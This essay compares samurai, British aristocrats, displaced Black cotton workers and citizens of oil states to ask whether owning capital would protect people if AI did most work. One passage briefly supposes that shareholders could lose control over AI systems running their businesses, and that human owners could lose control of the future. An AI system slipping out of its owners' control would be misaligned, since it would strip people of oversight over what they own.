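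Most samurai stayed out of the revolts. Yamada attributes this partly to a policy he calls "elite redeployment," in which the government took away the whole group's privileges but gave new positions to members with skills or money, who would have made the most dangerous rebels. By one estimate, about 30% of former samurai found work in the new state, where they initially held nearly 80% of public jobs. They also joined the police, and Satsuma alone supplied many of Tokyo's first patrolmen. Others became teachers. In 1879 there were 677 private middle schools and only 107 public ones. Former samurai had opened many of the private schools, and the government later took over most of the schools they ran.

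Until 1890, the government also lent former samurai money to start businesses. Of 342 such projects in one survey, 46% made money, 19% lost it and the rest had mixed results. By another estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from state employment or business. A large minority did not, and many of them became poor.

Many samurai found work, as these figures show, but the jobs may not be what prevented a wider revolt. The rebels came from separate domains and coordinated badly. The government had a modern army, and in 1877 it cut the land tax, partly to stop rural landlords from backing the rebels. The jobs probably helped, since men who had just become officials had something to lose, but it is hard to say how much.

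Samurai families did well for decades afterwards. Ichimura, Sawada and colleagues (2025), in *The Last or Lasting Samurai*, studied directories of prominent people published between 1903 and 1939. Families of samurai descent were about 5% of the population but made up 12 to 32% of each elite occupation. To study the role of education, Ichimura and colleagues compared boys who turned 13 just before and just after their prefecture opened a second public secondary school. The new schools raised the number of samurai sons who became senior officials or politicians by 79%, but had no clear effect on how many became business leaders. Among commoners the pattern was reversed. Most of the additional samurai officials did not have prominent fathers, so they were not simply inheriting their fathers' positions.

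The samurai were no longer a class with its own income and legal rights, but former samurai still ran the country. An individual's prospects depended much more on education and connections than on the government bonds that had replaced samurai stipends.

### Why Britain needed aristocrats

From about 1550 to 1880, a small group of landed families dominated British government. Until the nineteenth century, people usually obtained public offices by purchase or patronage and treated them as private property, as the economist Douglas Allen describes in *Purchase, Patronage, and Professions*. In *A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy*, Allen (2009) argues that aristocrats provided a valuable service as trustworthy officials, though many people at the time and since have seen the system as plain corruption.

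His argument starts from how hard it was to judge an official's work. If an ambassador returned without a treaty or a captain lost his ship, the king could not easily tell whether the man had been unlucky, lazy or bribed. Paying for results would not work well when results depended so much on chance. The Crown could instead choose people who would lose a great deal if it stopped trusting them.

Aristocrats put their wealth into what Allen calls *hostage capital*, meaning investments that lose much of their value if the owner falls out of favor. Panickssery's *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital* describes how families tied up their fortunes in country estates and a way of life that were worth little without royal favor. Suppose an official can gain £5,000 by taking a bribe, with a one in four chance that the Crown will drop him because of it. The bribe is worth taking if he has nothing to lose,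 but if disgrace would cost him £40,000 in property and position, his expected loss is £10,000 and he does better to stay honest. Honest officials could also fall from favor through bad luck, so the posts had to pay well enough to make the risk worthwhile, which would help explain why aristocrats became so rich.

In the nineteenth century, better clocks, maps, statistics and communications made officials easier to supervise. Governments could then hire salaried professionals and dismiss those who did badly, whatever their background. Most offices in Britain were salaried by about 1850, and in 1871 the government stopped the sale of army commissions and compensated the officers who had bought them. Alexis de Tocqueville had earlier described how French nobles kept their privileges after royal officials took over their work.

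Allen's theory explains a good deal, including why a landed estate mattered more than cash for entering the elite. But it is hard to test, because most of its evidence is customs that nepotism could also explain. A reviewer for the Independent Institute complains that Allen ignores how "the Crown" worked behind the scenes, even though his theory depends on its ability to punish disloyalty. The theory also doesn't fully explain the timing. If aristocrats held power because governments needed trustworthy officials, they should have lost it soon after 1850, but they dominated cabinets for decades longer, while they still had land, money and seats in Parliament.

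### Did cheap grain ruin the aristocracy?

The best-known account of what happened next is the historian David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990). He argues that in 1870 some 7,000 landed men and their families were the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe. They owned about three-quarters of the land in England and Wales. Then cheap grain and meat from the Americas drove down farm prices. Tenants could no longer afford their old rents, and some landowners lost as much as half of their farm income in the fifteen to twenty years after 1878.

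Taxes made things worse. In 1894 the government introduced an estate duty with a top rate of 8%, which reached 40% in 1920 and 65% by 1941. Many families sold land to pay taxes and debts, or because they feared worse was coming. A writer in the *Estates Gazette* estimated that about a quarter of England changed hands between roughly 1910 and 1924.

The historian Lawrence Stone admired the book but complained in the London Review of Books that it gave thousands of figures about individuals and almost no statistics about the whole class. It was unclear, for example, how the *Estates Gazette* writer knew how much land had been sold, or how many sellers had stayed rich. Four-fifths of the aristocrats who served in the First World War came home, though the book's long lists of dead heirs suggest that the war destroyed a generation of them.

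Probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die, can fill part of this gap. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) used them to measure the wealth of hereditary peers, whose titles are inherited and until recently could bring a seat in the House of Lords. Of the 4,014 who died in those years, 3,074 have a known probate value. Peers did not become poorer during the late nineteenth-century farming depression, either in real terms or compared with the rest of the country.

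The estimated start of the decline depends partly on how the peers are sorted. The 2022 article dates serious decline to the Second World War. Sorting the same 3,074 peers by the year they took their titles puts the turning point in 1922, and sorting them by year of death puts it in 1935. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a man who inherited in the 1920s might not die until the 1940s. By any of these dates, the decline started decades after grain prices collapsed.

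The records also show no reliable link between peers' wealth and farmland prices. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet the average peer left more than before, even after adjusting for inflation. Between the 1930s and the 1970s farmland prices rose at least sixfold, but peers' fortunes did not rise with them. Peers' wealth followed that of other rich people much more closely. When the average wealth of the richest 1% fell by 10%, the amount peers left fell by about 9%. Inheritance tax seems to have further reduced the amount they left, probably because they put more effort into avoiding it by giving property away or placing it in trusts.

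Even after the decline, most peers were rich. Over the whole period, peers left an average of about £11.9 million in 2018 prices, and the median peer was a millionaire in every decade.

However, the figures leave out *settled* land, which was legally reserved for later heirs and included many of the largest estates. A fall in the value of that land would show up only indirectly, through its holder's income, so the lack of a link with farmland prices is less surprising. The figures also leave out trusts and many gifts, so some of the wealth that seems to have been lost after 1920 may have been hidden. Governments also gave peerages to businessmen who were much wealthier than the old landed peers. This raised the average and, according to the 2022 article, hid some of the decline between the wars.

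The probates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that cheap grain made peers poor, but they are weaker evidence about the thousands of untitled squires, who had smaller estates and fewer other investments. Stone thought most squires had lost their fortunes and political power by the 1920s.

### How the aristocrats lost political power

Landed families lost much of their political power while they were still getting richer. Extensions of the vote in 1867 and 1884 weakened their hold on elections. From 1872 tenants could vote in secret, so landlords could no longer check whether they had voted as told. After 1888 elected county councils took over most local administration from magistrates, who were mainly landowners.

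British aristocrats played a significant part in politics until at least the First World War, as Adonis (2009) notes in *Aristocracy, Agriculture and Liberalism*, even though politicians of the 1880s believed that they were introducing democracy. But there were limits to what the aristocrats could get. When cheap American grain arrived, German landowners won a tariff against it in 1879, while Britain, where far more voters bought bread than sold wheat, continued to let it in freely.

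The House of Lords could still reject any bill. In 1909 it rejected a budget that raised taxes on the rich and introduced new taxes on land. The Liberal government called two elections over the dispute and stayed in office after both. Its Parliament Act of 1911 stopped the Lords from blocking tax and spending bills and let them delay most others for only about two years. The Lords passed the act by 131 to 114, after the king had agreed to create enough Liberal peers to outvote them if necessary.

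In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. A second Parliament Act, in 1949, cut the time the Lords could delay bills to one year. From 1958 governments could appoint large numbers of life peers, who sit in the Lords but cannot pass on their seats. A 1999 act removed most hereditary peers but let 92 stay temporarily. Parliament passed an act abolishing the last hereditary seats in 2026. To get it through, the government agreed to give life peerages to some of those losing their seats.

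The peers lost their veto in 1911, before their wealth began to fall, so they did not lose it because they had become poor. Their wealth also did not protect the veto once an elected government was determined to remove it. It is more plausible that losing the veto contributed to their later loss of wealth, because after 1911 the Lords could not stop the taxes that reduced large fortunes. However, the two world wars were a major reason why governments wanted the money.

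The British aristocrats declined more slowly than the samurai in large part because they owned property. A Japanese official could end a stipend by removing it from the budget, but reducing a British landowner's income took decades of legislation and taxation, which gave him time to sell land, buy shares and hire lawyers.

### Would owning capital protect people from AI?

Some people expect that if AI did most of the work, humans could live off the machines they owned, as British aristocrats lived off their land. Others think human owners would lose their position, as the aristocrats did, even without violence or theft. Landowners had most of the country's capital and controlled Parliament at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but within 200 years they had become a minor force.

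The argument rests on several points. A new economy needs new kinds of capital. Factories and railways could earn much more than farmland, and many of the people who built them had started with little. Landowners could not protect themselves simply by buying a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that funded themselves from their own profits. They also could not charge a manufacturer the full amount a site was worth to him, because he knew far more than they did about a factory's profits. Shareholders often have little control over the managers who run their companies, and might have even less over AI systems that worked faster and understood the business better.

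If newcomers keep some of the gains in every generation, the original owners' share shrinks. Suppose total wealth doubles each generation. Newcomers take half of the increase, existing owners divide the other half in proportion to what they have, and nobody spends any capital. The original owners' wealth then grows by half each generation, while their share of the total falls by a quarter. After ten generations they own less than 6% of the total, but they are about 58 times richer than at the start. If newcomers took only 1% of each increase, the original owners would still own about 95% after ten generations. The original owners will almost certainly lose some of their share, but they could lose it very slowly.

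The heirs of the British nobility are still rich, and losing most of one's share of the economy may not matter much to someone with a large and growing income. Human owners could also stay rich under this argument, which is mainly about power. If it is right, they would lose control of the future even if they lived in great comfort.

Probate records are the most direct evidence on whether old owners become poor, and they show that British peers did not. They also suggest that many peers had moved into other kinds of capital before farmland values collapsed, but this is an inference from the timing, because probate records give only a single total for each estate.

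The evidence is less useful for judging whether owners of old capital lose out to owners of new capital. Peers kept pace with other rich people partly because governments kept giving peerages to successful businessmen. The old landed families had much less wealth than these newcomers, as we would expect if old capital loses out. Yet the new peers' families also lost wealth, and the difference between the two groups eventually disappeared. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% by the early 1980s. Newcomers with better investments cannot explain this fall, because successful newcomers would have joined the richest 1%. Taxes and other consequences of the two world wars probably explain more of it.

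Probate records cannot show whether owners keep political power, but the history of the House of Lords supports the argument on this point. Aristocrats lost control of the state while they were still among the richest people in the country. However, they lost it to other people, through elections and acts of Parliament, and not to the managers of their investments.

British landowners also fared unusually well, because the governments that took away their political power taxed their property but otherwise left most of it alone. New governments in Russia after 1917 and in much of eastern Europe after 1945 seized landowners' estates with little or no compensation.

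## Black farm workers and the mechanization of cotton

Unlike Britain's landowners, who lost their political power while they were still rich, Black farm workers in the American South gained political rights while they were losing their work. Between 1940 and 1970 cotton planters stopped needing most of them, and in the same decades Black Southerners won back the vote and ended legal segregation. Groups therefore do not always lose influence when others stop needing them.

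### Needed but powerless

The Civil War freed four million enslaved people, and Black men gained the right to vote soon afterwards. From 1890, southern states took it away with poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only primaries. For the next fifty years, fewer than 10% of southern Black people were registered to vote, according to *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012).

Most Black farmers worked someone else's land, many as sharecroppers. A sharecropper grew cotton with the planter's mule and tools and kept part of the crop, often half. Until the harvest he lived on credit from the planter or a local merchant, who set the interest and kept the accounts. After a bad year he might still owe money, which gave the planter a claim on his work the next season.

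Planters used their political power to keep Black farm workers. Anti-enticement laws barred planters from hiring each other's workers, and vagrancy laws made it a crime to be out of work and homeless. Historians disagree about how well these laws worked, since many families changed landlords. But Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, find little dispute that planters valued Black labor immensely and used both rewards and threats to keep it.

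The rewards were part of what economists call *paternalism*. A planter might pay for a doctor, feed a family through a poor season or speak to the sheriff on a worker's behalf. Above all, he offered protection from white violence, which was valuable because workers had little protection under the law. Some planters in the Mississippi Delta, the cotton region in the northwest of the state, resisted the Ku Klux Klan to avoid losing workers. But planters also threatened violence themselves. Scarce labor gave them a reason to use coercion, as it had for landowners in eastern Europe.

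### The mechanical picker

Tractors had replaced mules and horses on many American farms by the 1940s, but cotton planters still needed people to weed in summer and pick in the fall. The inventor John Rust showed a working mechanical picker in Mississippi in 1936. Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention* recounts that a Jackson newspaper proposed sinking the machine in the Mississippi River because people feared it would put millions out of work. Commercial production began in 1948, when International Harvester started selling a machine that pulled cotton off the plant with moist, barbed, rotating spindles.

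The table shows how the machines spread. The dates come from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) and the costs from *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003). The costs are in cents per pound of cotton at 1960 prices. "Delta" here means Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Missouri.

| Region | Machines pick 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 |
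|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 |
| Delta | 1953 | 14 | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 |

In the Delta, picking cotton by machine was already cheaper than picking it by hand in 1949, but machines took another decade and a half to displace most pickers. One reason is that the crop still needed weeding by hand until chemical weedkillers replaced that work in the late 1950s, and planters who kept families for the weeding could also use them at harvest.

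The agricultural census counted about 926,000 Black farm operators in 1920, most of them tenants. The number dropped to about 560,000 by 1950 and 273,000 by 1959. In the twelve main states that used spindle pickers, hand picking fell by about 9% a year between 1949 and 1964, a total drop of roughly three-quarters.

### Did workers leave, or did machines replace them?

Planters often said that they bought machines because their workers had left. The Mississippi flood of 1927 lets us test this claim. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross opened refugee camps, but local planters largely controlled them. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and planters could apply to have their workers sent back. This treatment destroyed much of the trust that paternalism depended on. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, reported the abuses and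 listed jobs in northern cities.

Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar dry counties in the same states. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by 14% in the flooded counties relative to the others, and the gap lasted until at least 1970. By 1940 farmers in the flooded counties also had substantially more machinery. This difference kept growing, whereas it should have appeared at once and then faded if farmers had only been replacing what the water had ruined. Counties along other large southern rivers, which had not flooded, showed no similar change.

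The loss of workers after the flood led planters to mechanize. They had not wanted to, and the value of their land did not jump afterwards, which suggests that cheap labor had served them well. But tractors were still rare in the area in the 1930s, and the flood does little to explain why hand picking ended after 1948.

For those later years, Peterson and Kislev had attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to better-paid factory work and 21% to machines. Grove and Heinicke doubted this because a shortage of workers should have forced growers to raise pay, but pay for picking fell by 31% after inflation between 1949 and 1964. Using better data on costs, they attributed 47% of the decline to cheaper machine harvesting and only 4% to higher wages elsewhere.

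These shares depend on which variables are included. When Grove and Heinicke left crop yields out of their equation for growers' demand, the machines' share dropped to 10% and that of outside wages rose to 26%. Government policy also mattered. The federal Soil Bank program paid growers to plant grass instead of cotton in 1956–58 and 1964, and in those years hand picking declined more than one and a half times as fast as usual. The fall in pay is better evidence than these shares that demand for pickers was shrinking faster than supply. It does not show that the mechanical picker caused most of the migration north, and Heinicke had earlier estimated that the machine accounted for at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s.

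### Planters and the welfare state

Planters had good reason to dislike federal welfare, because a worker with a government pension or unemployment pay would depend less on his landlord, and the landlord would have to spend more on supervision and on replacing people who left. Alston and Ferrie (1985) argue in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture* that southern legislators resisted the welfare programs of the 1930s for this reason. Southern Democrats rarely faced serious opponents, so they stayed in Congress for decades and came to chair many of its committees. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm and domestic workers, who included most Black workers in the South. But Treasury officials had also asked for this exclusion because they expected trouble collecting the tax.

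*Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South* (Alston and Ferrie, 1993) extends the argument to the 1950s and 1960s. Once machines picked the cotton, planters had much less use for loyal, dependent workers and so less reason to block welfare. They might even have welcomed it, since the government could then support old and unemployed workers who would otherwise have turned to planters for help.

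The timing is a problem for this account. A reviewer for the Independent Institute asks why southern members of Congress stopped defending parts of paternalism before the picker was in wide use. For instance, Congress brought regularly employed farm workers into old-age insurance in 1950, when machines picked less than a tenth of the national crop. The objection holds at least in part, though planters may have seen the change coming and the new rules still left out many seasonal pickers. The reviewer thinks a better example is the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that lent money to poor tenants and sought fairer contracts for them. Planters and their representatives protested more as it grew, and Congress abolished it in 1946.

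### Cotton's decline and the civil rights movement

The sociologist Doug McAdam connects cotton to civil rights more directly. After federal troops left the South in the 1870s, the region's elite controlled race relations for more than fifty years. In *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (1999), McAdam restates the argument of his 1982 book that the decline of cotton, especially after 1930, helped to undermine this control. The decline contributed to a huge migration out of the states where few Black people could vote. Most migrants settled in seven large industrial states that often decided presidential elections. McAdam calculates that if Black voters had reversed their support for the two main candidates in 1944 and 1948, the Republican Thomas Dewey would have won both elections.

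The timing of the mechanical picker's spread fits this history less well. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began their bus boycott in 1955, but machines did not pick a tenth of Alabama's cotton until 1961. Mississippi reached that point in 1953, and its white leaders fought civil rights as hard as any in the country. If planters' need for labor had been the main obstacle, Mississippi should have given way first. This comparison does not refute McAdam's broader argument, because low cotton prices, acreage limits and wartime factory jobs had been weakening the old system well before the picker.

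Migrants changed politics in the places they moved to, as Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2021) show in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences*. More than 4 million Black people left the South between 1940 and 1970. Comparing places with many and few migrants could mislead, because migrants may have chosen places that were already becoming more liberal. Calderon and colleagues therefore used earlier migrants' destinations to predict where later migrants would go. For example, railroads had long carried people from Mississippi to Chicago, so when more people left Mississippi, the method predicts more arrivals in Chicago, regardless of Chicago's politics at the time.

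By this method, each percentage point added to a county's Black population share raised the Democratic share of the vote for Congress by 1.8 points. Outside the South, the Democrats were by then the party more committed to civil rights. Members of Congress from districts that received more migrants were also more likely to sign petitions to force civil rights bills out of committees where southern Democrats were blocking them. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) opened more local branches in these areas, and the Congress of Racial Equality held more protests.

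The migrants' own votes can't account for an effect of this size. Calderon and colleagues estimate that about seven white voters must have switched to the Democrats for every ten Black migrants. Protests were more common where industrial unions were strong and workers were in demand, which suggests Black and white workers cooperated more easily when they were not competing for scarce jobs. Northern newspapers were also more likely to report southern lynchings if their county had received many migrants. But before 1964 civil rights mostly meant changing the South, which required little of northern whites. Many of them moved away when Black families arrived, and northern cities became more segregated.

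Leaving gave these migrants a political voice. A sharecropper who left Mississippi gained a vote that his old landlord could not take away, and his new representative in Congress could oppose the landlord's representative.

### Organizers, courts and the Cold War

Black Southerners also had to organize themselves, which did not follow automatically from planters' falling demand for labor. McAdam's *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930–1970* stresses the role of Black churches, Black colleges and southern branches of the NAACP. Many churches had been conservative and more concerned with the afterlife than with politics. Local leaders had to persuade congregations that protest was part of their faith, and in Mississippi some clergy still resisted this in the 1960s.

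The NAACP's legal campaign against segregated schools began in the mid-1930s, and its chances improved after Franklin Roosevelt started appointing Supreme Court justices in 1937. The Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944 and segregated public schools in 1954. Judges did not need Black votes to stay in office, so litigation let the movement bypass southern politicians.

By 1999 McAdam had come to think that the Cold War mattered more than cotton. Roosevelt won by huge margins but would not back a law against lynching. Harry Truman was politically weaker, yet in 1948 he ordered the armed forces to desegregate, and angry southern Democrats ran their own candidate against him. McAdam explains the difference by pointing to American diplomats, who were warning that the Soviet Union used American racism to discredit the United States abroad. In 1952 the Justice Department made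 the same point to the Supreme Court in the school segregation case. This is good evidence that foreign policy influenced federal officials, but McAdam may understate Truman's domestic motives. By McAdam's own calculation, Truman would have lost in 1948 without strong Black support.

### What the vote brought

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests in the seven southern states that still used them. In those states, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 34% in 1964 to 57% in 1968. In Mississippi, the share was under 8% just before the act, according to NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary of Cascio and Washington's research.

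Cascio and Washington asked whether more public money went to places with many new voters. They looked at state grants to local governments. These grants supplied nearly 40% of local revenue in the South and went mostly to schools. Counties with many Black residents might have received more money anyway, for example because of school desegregation. Cascio and Washington therefore compared the shift in grants toward such counties in states that had lost their literacy tests with the shift in southern states that had not relied on them in this period.

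Over the next fifteen years, in the states that had lost their tests, state money per person rose by about 5% more for each additional 10 points in a county's Black population share, beyond any similar shift in the other states. The average county gained 12.4%. NBER's summary links the gain to higher turnout in the same communities. A later version of the study put the average gain at 16.4%, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015).

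County grants do not show directly who benefited, but the share of Black teenagers in school also rose in these areas. Very few Black politicians held state office in the period, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. George Wallace, who had promised permanent segregation when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, courted Black voters in the 1970s. The new voters' influence did not depend on demand for their labor in the cotton fields.

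### The people who stayed

Political rights did not replace the lost jobs. People with more schooling were more likely to leave the South, and many of those who stayed had little experience outside farm work. Some moved to nearby small towns, where work was also scarce. Much of the Delta is still among the poorest parts of the country.

Local officials who no longer needed workers could also neglect them. In 1962, after civil rights workers began registering voters in Leflore County, Mississippi, the county stopped distributing the surplus federal food that many Black families relied on in winter. Planters evicted some of the people who tried to register. In 1967 the federal minimum wage first covered many farm workers, at $1 an hour, and Delta planters cut back further on hand weeding. As on the Australian cattle stations, the law required higher pay when employers already had a substitute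 for the workers.

Federal money helped machines replace cotton pickers. After World War II, Congress doubled funding for agricultural research, which helped scientists adapt cotton plants, chemicals and processing equipment to the new machines. The Soil Bank paid growers to plant less cotton, but pickers who lost work as a result received no payment. Grove and Heinicke note that proposals to retrain or relocate displaced farm workers failed.

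## Citizens of oil states

Citizens of many oil states are in nearly the opposite position to Black farm workers in the South, who lost their jobs and won the vote in the same decades. The governments of these oil states may give citizens jobs, free schooling and cheap fuel, but little say in how the country is run. The usual explanation is that a government with oil to sell does not need its citizens' taxes.

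### Governments that can do without taxpayers

Political scientists call such a country a *rentier state*. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, where he defined it as a state that receives large rents from foreigners. Oil exporters fit this definition well because oil usually sells for far more than it costs to pump, much of the profit can go straight to the government, and the industry employs few people. Money from coffee exports goes first to many farmers, so a government that wants a share has to tax them.

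The theory draws on the history of early modern England and France, where subjects demanded representation in return when kings tried to raise taxes. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes research suggesting that oil can undo this kind of bargain. Rulers in Kuwait and Qatar had once relied on merchants for revenue and had to listen to them. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made both governments less accountable to the merchants. In Kuwait the change was partly a buyout, in which the merchants grew rich on imports and government contracts and largely stayed out of politics.

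The political scientist John Waterbury questioned the link between taxes and democracy, arguing that harsh taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but had never turned into pressure for democracy.

### How oil might keep autocrats in power

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored how democratic each country was from 0 to 10 and measured oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He checked whether oil wealth predicted the democracy score five years later, after controlling for the earlier score, income, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

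A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, as the theory predicts. The loss was greater in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

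Ross also tested several explanations for the effect. If an explanation is right, adding a measure of it to the calculation should shrink the estimated effect of oil.

One explanation is that governments with oil money can tax people lightly, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. Countries that relied more on taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and accounting for these taxes reduced oil's estimated effect on democracy by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy faded after two or three years, which suggests that people respond to higher taxes quickly or not at all.

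Governments can also use oil money to buy support with jobs, subsidies and favors. Higher government spending was associated with less democracy, but it accounted for only about 7% of oil's effect on democracy. A rich state might also prevent independent businesses and associations from forming, leaving nobody able to press for political rights. Ross had no direct measure of such groups, so he used the size of the government as a rough substitute. Including it did not reduce oil's effect.

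Governments can also use oil revenue to fund repression. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, and ethnic tension did not explain the difference, but they did not have unusually large numbers of soldiers. Military spending accounted for about 6% of oil's effect, though this result was barely significant.

The last explanation is that oil can raise incomes without changing the kind of work people do. Industrialization moves people into skilled jobs, which give them bargaining power and practice in thinking for themselves. Countries with more people in industry were more democratic, but Ross found only weak evidence that oil kept people out of industrial jobs. School enrollment made no clear difference.

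Even if we could add these reductions, they would total about 30%, so most of oil's apparent effect remains unexplained. Crude measures may be part of the reason. Another possibility is that something other than oil was making these countries less democratic.

### Does oil really cause autocracy?

Ten of the fifteen countries most reliant on oil in Ross's data were in the Middle East or North Africa, so a regional difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of oil. When Ross allowed for features of the Arabian Peninsula, oil's effect shrank by about 60% but remained statistically significant. The effect was not significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

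In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) made that second kind of comparison with much more data, going back to 1800. Comparing a country with itself over time rules out causes that stay the same. Venezuela's colonial history, for example, is the same before and after an oil boom, so it can't explain why the country's politics changed. Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Greater resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in 8 of them and more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no harm to democracy in their statistical tests.

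Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that the harm began only around 1980. Data from most of the earlier years provide little evidence about oil's effects, because few countries produced much of it. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976, or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

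If oil money protects autocrats, it should do so only once they control the money. The table shows a country's average chance of becoming democratic in a given year.

| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | $100 or more | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more. Comparing an oil state only with its own past would not show this difference.

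The estimated effect depends heavily on the assumed date of the change. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984, and they acknowledge they cannot prove the nationalizations were responsible. The 1980s and early 1990s also brought a wave of new democracies in Latin America and eastern Europe, which had fewer large oil exporters than the Middle East, so geography may explain part of the gap.

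Smith and Waldner (2021) go further in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They argue that other researchers have mistaken the effects of particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide effect of oil. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent also find no reliable long-run effect in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* But Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied considerably between regions and political systems. Schmoll and Swenson point out in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still have not reached a consensus.

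A newer approach is to study countries whose oil production has declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries where production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points in those where production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell after the peak, protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive.

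Political trouble might also cause the decline in production, if a government in crisis neglects its oil fields. This is less likely because the democracy scores followed the general trend until the peak. The improvement was limited. Countries whose production peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and after the peak they mostly stopped falling further behind rather than catching up.

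Oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. The evidence that oil destroys democracies is much weaker. Andersen and Ross themselves note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

### A tax experiment in Congo

It is hard to tell by comparing countries whether taxes make people demand a say in government, because a government might grant political rights first to raise taxes later. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested the idea with an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most residents had never registered with the state or received a request for formal taxes. In 2016 Weigel and the provincial government randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods would have a property tax campaign, so other differences between the neighborhoods should have roughly evened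 out.

The campaign raised the share of people paying the tax from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then measured whether residents attended government town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government's performance. Roughly 21% did so in the taxed neighborhoods, compared with 16% in the others. Taking part cost the average person as much as their household earned in a day. People in taxed neighborhoods also came to believe that the government collected more money, lost less of it and had a greater duty to provide public services. Most of them had paid nothing, so being asked to pay may itself have made a difference.

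This is strong evidence that taxation can lead people to make more demands, at least in a poor city where the state had hardly taxed anyone. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments give in to those demands, which the rentier theory also requires. The research center ICTD adds that the experiment can't show whether the effect fades as people get used to paying, or whether a small increase in an existing tax would have the same result.

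### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Autocrats with similar amounts of oil money have treated their citizens very differently. In *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that applies rentier theory to AI, Drago and Laine (2025) use an example from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been very poor when their rulers took power in the 1970s. Sultan Qaboos of Oman expanded public services, and the child death rate fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil money for itself, and the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

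Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. When Qaboos took power in 1970, rebels held much of the southern region of Dhofar, and he used new schools, clinics and roads as well as soldiers to win it back. Unrest still won benefits in 2011, when protests led him to promise 50,000 new jobs. But Omanis gained little control over the government. They elect an advisory assembly, but political parties are illegal and the sultan has final authority. In 2025 Oman announced the first personal income tax in the Gulf, to start in 2028, but only about the richest 1% would pay it, so it is unlikely to change much.

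Migrants do much of the work in the Gulf monarchies. They make up about two-fifths of the population in Oman and nearly nine-tenths in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Their right to stay usually depends on an employer, so a worker who strikes risks deportation. The Gulf economies could not run without migrants, but employers can easily replace any one of them from abroad. Citizens, whose work matters less to the economy, get subsidies and secure government jobs. The rulers have more to fear from discontented citizens, whom they cannot easily deport.

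Norway's voters already controlled the government when companies found the first large oil field in 1969. The country had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, with working courts, a free press and little corruption. The state taxes oil profits heavily and invests the money in a national fund, which was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that limits how much of the fund they spend.

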